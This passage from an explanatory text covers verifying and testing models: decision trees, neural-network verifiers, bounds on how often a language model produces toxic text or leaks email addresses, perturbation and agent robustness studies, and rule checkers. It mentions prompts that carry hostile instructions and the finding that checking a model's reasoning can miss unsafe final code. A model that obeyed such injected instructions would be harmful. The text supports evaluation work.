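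Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, looked for redundant conditions in trees that two learning programs had built from public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's contained at least one. One path in a tree about thyroid disease had 40 tests, but five or six measurements were enough to guarantee its answer. Even trees that are provably as small as possible can contain redundant conditions. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports a path with a redundant condition in a textbook example with only three leaves.

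A program can shorten the explanation by dropping conditions for as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the answer. In tests by Izza and colleagues, this took well under a second per tree on average. The result may not be the shortest possible explanation, since finding that is NP-complete, but every condition left in it is necessary.

### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some range, including untested ones. The small network from an earlier section, f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3), shows the usual approach. Suppose we want to prove that f(x) never exceeds 2.5 when x is between 0 and 4. The first unit's output is between 0 and 3 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so the difference is at most 3. This limit is too loose to prove the property, because the first unit gives 3 only when x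 = 4, where the second gives 1.

The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 3, where the second unit switches on. Below 3, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 2, so f(x) is at most 2. Above 3, both units are on and f(x) equals 2. The property holds in both parts, so it is proved.

The split at 3 is also a test in the network's equivalent decision tree. A verifier of this kind builds only the part of the tree needed for the proof, whereas Monke and colleagues acknowledge that converting the whole network into a tree can still become impractical for tasks such as image recognition.

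Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how well the best verification tools perform in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each case in the competition consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. The largest network had 138 million weights.

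The properties are narrow, though. Many cases test whether tiny changes to an image could change its label. The winning tool had earlier attempted 60,000 proofs for six networks trained to resist such changes. It had up to 1,000 seconds for each proof and ran out of time on 2,994. One of these networks labelled 85.4% of images correctly, but the tool could guarantee only 60.3% against changes of up to 2/255 of the full range in each pixel value.

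One group of cases does involve language. In these, a small network sorts sentences into two classes after another program has turned each sentence into 30 numbers. The proofs cover a box of numbers drawn around known rewordings of a sentence, so a new rewording could fall outside it.

A verifier also needs a mathematical definition of a correct answer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that anyone who could define correctness precisely for a whole task probably wouldn't need a neural network for it. A rule such as "no protein and low platelets means preeclampsia" is easy to formalise, but a goal such as "gives good advice to a worried patient" is not.

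### Putting limits on what a language model might write

None of the networks Ladner and colleagues describe is a language model that writes text. Such a model would be hard to check because the network is large, its input can be any text, and its output is a long series of random choices. Developers therefore usually check a sample of its replies.

Samples can easily miss rare failures. If 300 replies to one prompt are all acceptable, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of replies are unacceptable, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But if one reply in a thousand is unacceptable, a sample of 300 will contain no unacceptable replies 74% of the time. A service that answers such prompts a million times would produce about a thousand unacceptable replies.

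Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, found a way to calculate firm limits for short replies. Their program reads the model's next-token probabilities and explores the most probable partial replies first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply to "Diagnosis:" is acceptable only if it contains "preeclampsia":

1. The first forward pass gives "preeclampsia" a probability of 0.7 and "hypertension" 0.26.
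2. A second pass shows that a reply starting with "preeclampsia" ends there with probability 0.9. This complete reply has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the chance of an acceptable reply is at least 0.63.
3. A third pass shows that a reply starting with "hypertension" ends there with probability 0.5. This unacceptable reply has a probability of 0.13, so the chance of an acceptable one is at most 0.87.

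If the user requires at least 0.9, the model has already failed on this prompt, and the program can stop.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on prompts designed to draw out private email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%. On 300 prompts for toxic text, the new program showed that 279 were risky for Llama 3.3 70B and one was safe, leaving 20 undecided. Sampling with the same limit on forward passes settled only 34 of the prompts. The program took about two minutes per prompt.

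The replies were at most 32 tokens long, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The method also needs the model's probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a service that returns only text. Most importantly, each pair of limits applies to only one prompt. To generalize, the researchers drew prompts at random from a large collection of requests combined with hostile instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the collection's email prompts were risky for every model. That figure doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts.

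### What one wording shows about another

In a decision tree, all cases that reach the same leaf get the same answer, so testing one shows what the tree will answer for the rest. Prompts to a language model don't fall into groups that are guaranteed the same answer. A correct answer to one wording is evidence about how the model will answer similar wordings, but only further tests can show which of them it also gets right. For example, the instruction that solved the car wash question 100 times out of 100 mostly failed inside longer prompts.

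*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested models on altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems. A language model altered each problem in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the altered versions, leaving 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change kept the correct answer the same, while the seventh made the question unanswerable, so the model being tested should point out that it can't be answered.

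The table shows the first level at which each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. For o4-mini, which got 98% of the originals right, that threshold is about 78%.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | never | never | never | never |
| Spelling errors and other noise | never | never | never | 2 |
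| Formatting | never | never | never | never |
| Irrelevant sentences | never | never | 1 | never |
| Extra background | never | never | 3 | never |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

If these models answered one wording of a problem correctly, that was good evidence that they would answer paraphrases correctly, but poor evidence that they would do so when the problem included a misleading instruction, such as a command to disregard part of the task.

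The levels for unanswerable questions are different types, not degrees of severity. When a problem left out essential information, all four models pointed this out in 92–95% of cases. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o mini usually did the calculation anyway and objected in only 7–8% of cases. Phi-4 mini, the least accurate on the original problems, objected in 47%. A language model graded these responses, and Golsefid didn't compare its grades with human ones. The four models are well behind current ones, so the pattern matters more than the percentages.

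### Ten frontier models as agents

A model that works as an agent, using tools over many steps, takes in far more than one prompt. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents consists of work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon of tasks that involve many software tools. Each altered version of a task changed the user's request, the procedures to follow, the record of earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. The change removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which gave 12 altered versions of every task. All the versions could still be solved, though sometimes only by asking the user for missing information.

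On average, the alterations cost the models 21.8% of their score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. The table lists the models by their score on a general index of capability:

| Model | Capability index | Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1% | 40.8% |
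| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 15.5% | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 40.5% | 22.1% |

More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. The top three models lost an average of 8% on APEX-Agents and 17% on Toolathlon, while the other seven lost an average of 27% and 35%. However, the two DeepSeek models differ by one point in capability, and one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents.

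Some of this scatter may be noise. Each model attempted the 25 unaltered tasks in a benchmark only once, so one lucky or unlucky run on Toolathlon changed a model's starting score by four points. Kimi-K3's loss on APEX-Agents was small, but its starting score of 40 was also the lowest of all.

In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026), Lyu, Ma and colleagues found no dependable link either. They turned 620 science problems into conversations of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depended on earlier results. They inserted plausible flaws, such as a wrong premise or a changed unit, and tested eight models. Some models with higher accuracy on the clean problems lost more when flaws were added. Anyone planning to use a model for a job therefore has to test it on that job, with the kinds of bad input the job is likely to produce.

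### Forecasts and explanations after the event

An average score can't show which questions a model will get wrong. Knowledge of how models work suggests several clues, but researchers have tested only some of them to see whether they predict errors.

The number of dependent steps is the easiest predictor of failure to use. If a model solves 90% of ten-step problems and makes errors at a constant rate per step, it should solve 0.9⁴, or 66%, of forty-step problems. The experiment with relabelled disks in the Tower of Hanoi supported a formula of this kind. However, finding the error rate requires testing the model, and the rate isn't always constant. Lyu and colleagues also found that an error could go unnoticed for several turns, and that once it had spread beyond the turn where it started, it was more likely to persist than to disappear.

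Resemblance to a familiar problem is a weaker predictor of failure. In the altered-riddle study, models did worse on altered riddles when they remembered the originals well, but the researchers calculated this link from the same answers it describes. Sasaki and colleagues' formula for comparing quantities passed a stricter test by predicting a model's preferences in comparisons they hadn't used to fit it. Before asking a model to compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, someone with the formula could have expected trouble.

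Training data can also help predict a model's behavior. Hofmann and colleagues' best program predicted most of GPT-J's noun endings from the words in the model's training text, and *Case-Based or Rule-Based* predicted from the gaps in a model's training data which problems would be harder for it. Both predictions required knowledge of the training data, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

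Researchers have mostly used signals inside a model to explain errors after they happened. Nikankin and colleagues measured the support for the correct number on arithmetic problems that they already knew the model had got wrong, and Lindsey and colleagues traced an invented fact after the model had produced it. To predict errors, researchers would need to measure the same signals on new questions and identify which questions the model would get wrong before checking its answers.

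### Editing a rule and retraining a model

Raising the platelet cutoff in the preeclampsia tree from 100,000 to 120,000 changes the answer only for women who reach the last test with a count between the two numbers and have no other sign of organ trouble. Their answer changes from "gestational hypertension" to "preeclampsia". A program can compare the old and new trees leaf by leaf and prove that nobody else's answer has changed.

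Repairing a rule base can have wider effects because its rules interact. Tessa's builders added a reminder for users without an ID number, and some users then couldn't stop the messages. The builders could still find the cause by reading the transcripts and rules.

Changing a language model's weights to fix one behaviour can also affect others, because the same weights serve many purposes. For example, when Merullo and colleagues removed the components that a model used mainly for memorised text, its arithmetic also got worse, and they found this side effect only by testing.

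Users may see something similar when a developer releases a new version. In Xu and colleagues' results, GLM-5.2 scored higher than GLM-5.1 on both the original and altered APEX-Agents tasks, but on the altered Toolathlon tasks it scored 7.1%, compared with 18.7% for GLM-5.1. The study doesn't show what caused the decline, but anyone who had upgraded because of the APEX-Agents scores would not have expected it. Users can guard against such declines by keeping a large set of past cases, including ones the old version got right, and rerunning them all after every change. This can reveal new errors in those cases but can't rule them out elsewhere.

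### Adding rules and checkers

Some designs give part of the task to an explicit program. A language model could read a patient's notes and fill in her week of pregnancy, blood pressure and test results, and the preeclampsia tree could then make the diagnosis. The tree applies each condition without exception, so it can't treat a decisive condition as one clue among many, as happened in the car wash question. But the model can still misread the notes. If it copies a platelet count of 90,000 as 190,000, the tree will return the wrong diagnosis. A check for implausible values would catch a count of 9,000,000 but miss this error, because 190,000 is a plausible count.

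In another design, the model proposes an answer and a checker accepts or rejects it, as Lean does with proofs. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It accepts 855 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the checker is a second language model that makes many of the same mistakes and rejects only half of the wrong answers, about 5.5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

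A checker catches only what its rules describe. To detect private data, Wadhwa and colleagues searched replies for 3,294 known email addresses. The search finds exact copies of these, but it would miss a phone number or an email address written out in words. They looked for insecure code with fixed patterns, which can't cover every weakness.

Checking only a model's written reasoning can miss failures in its final answer. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models that drafted code in their reasoning before giving a final version. Of the drafts that passed a security check, 22% from one model and 49% from the other had more than a 10% chance of being followed by final code that failed it.

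Agents can already detect some failures through their tools, since a call to a missing tool returns an error message. Xu and colleagues found that removing a tool or listing one that didn't exist lowered Hunyuan-3-High's score by only about five points. Replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered it by 21 points. The tool still ran, so the agent got no sign that the description was wrong. Each figure comes from only about 20 altered tasks.

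The researchers also read the full records of 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task it had solved in its original form. Some of these were different versions of the same task. In 27 of the attempts, the model never flagged a value or conclusion as doubtful, and in 13 its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. An explicit rule wouldn't help if it relied on the same bad source. Xu and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that approves a forbidden refund because its policy document is out of date. A rule engine using that document would approve the refund too, and only a comparison with the current policy would catch the mistake.
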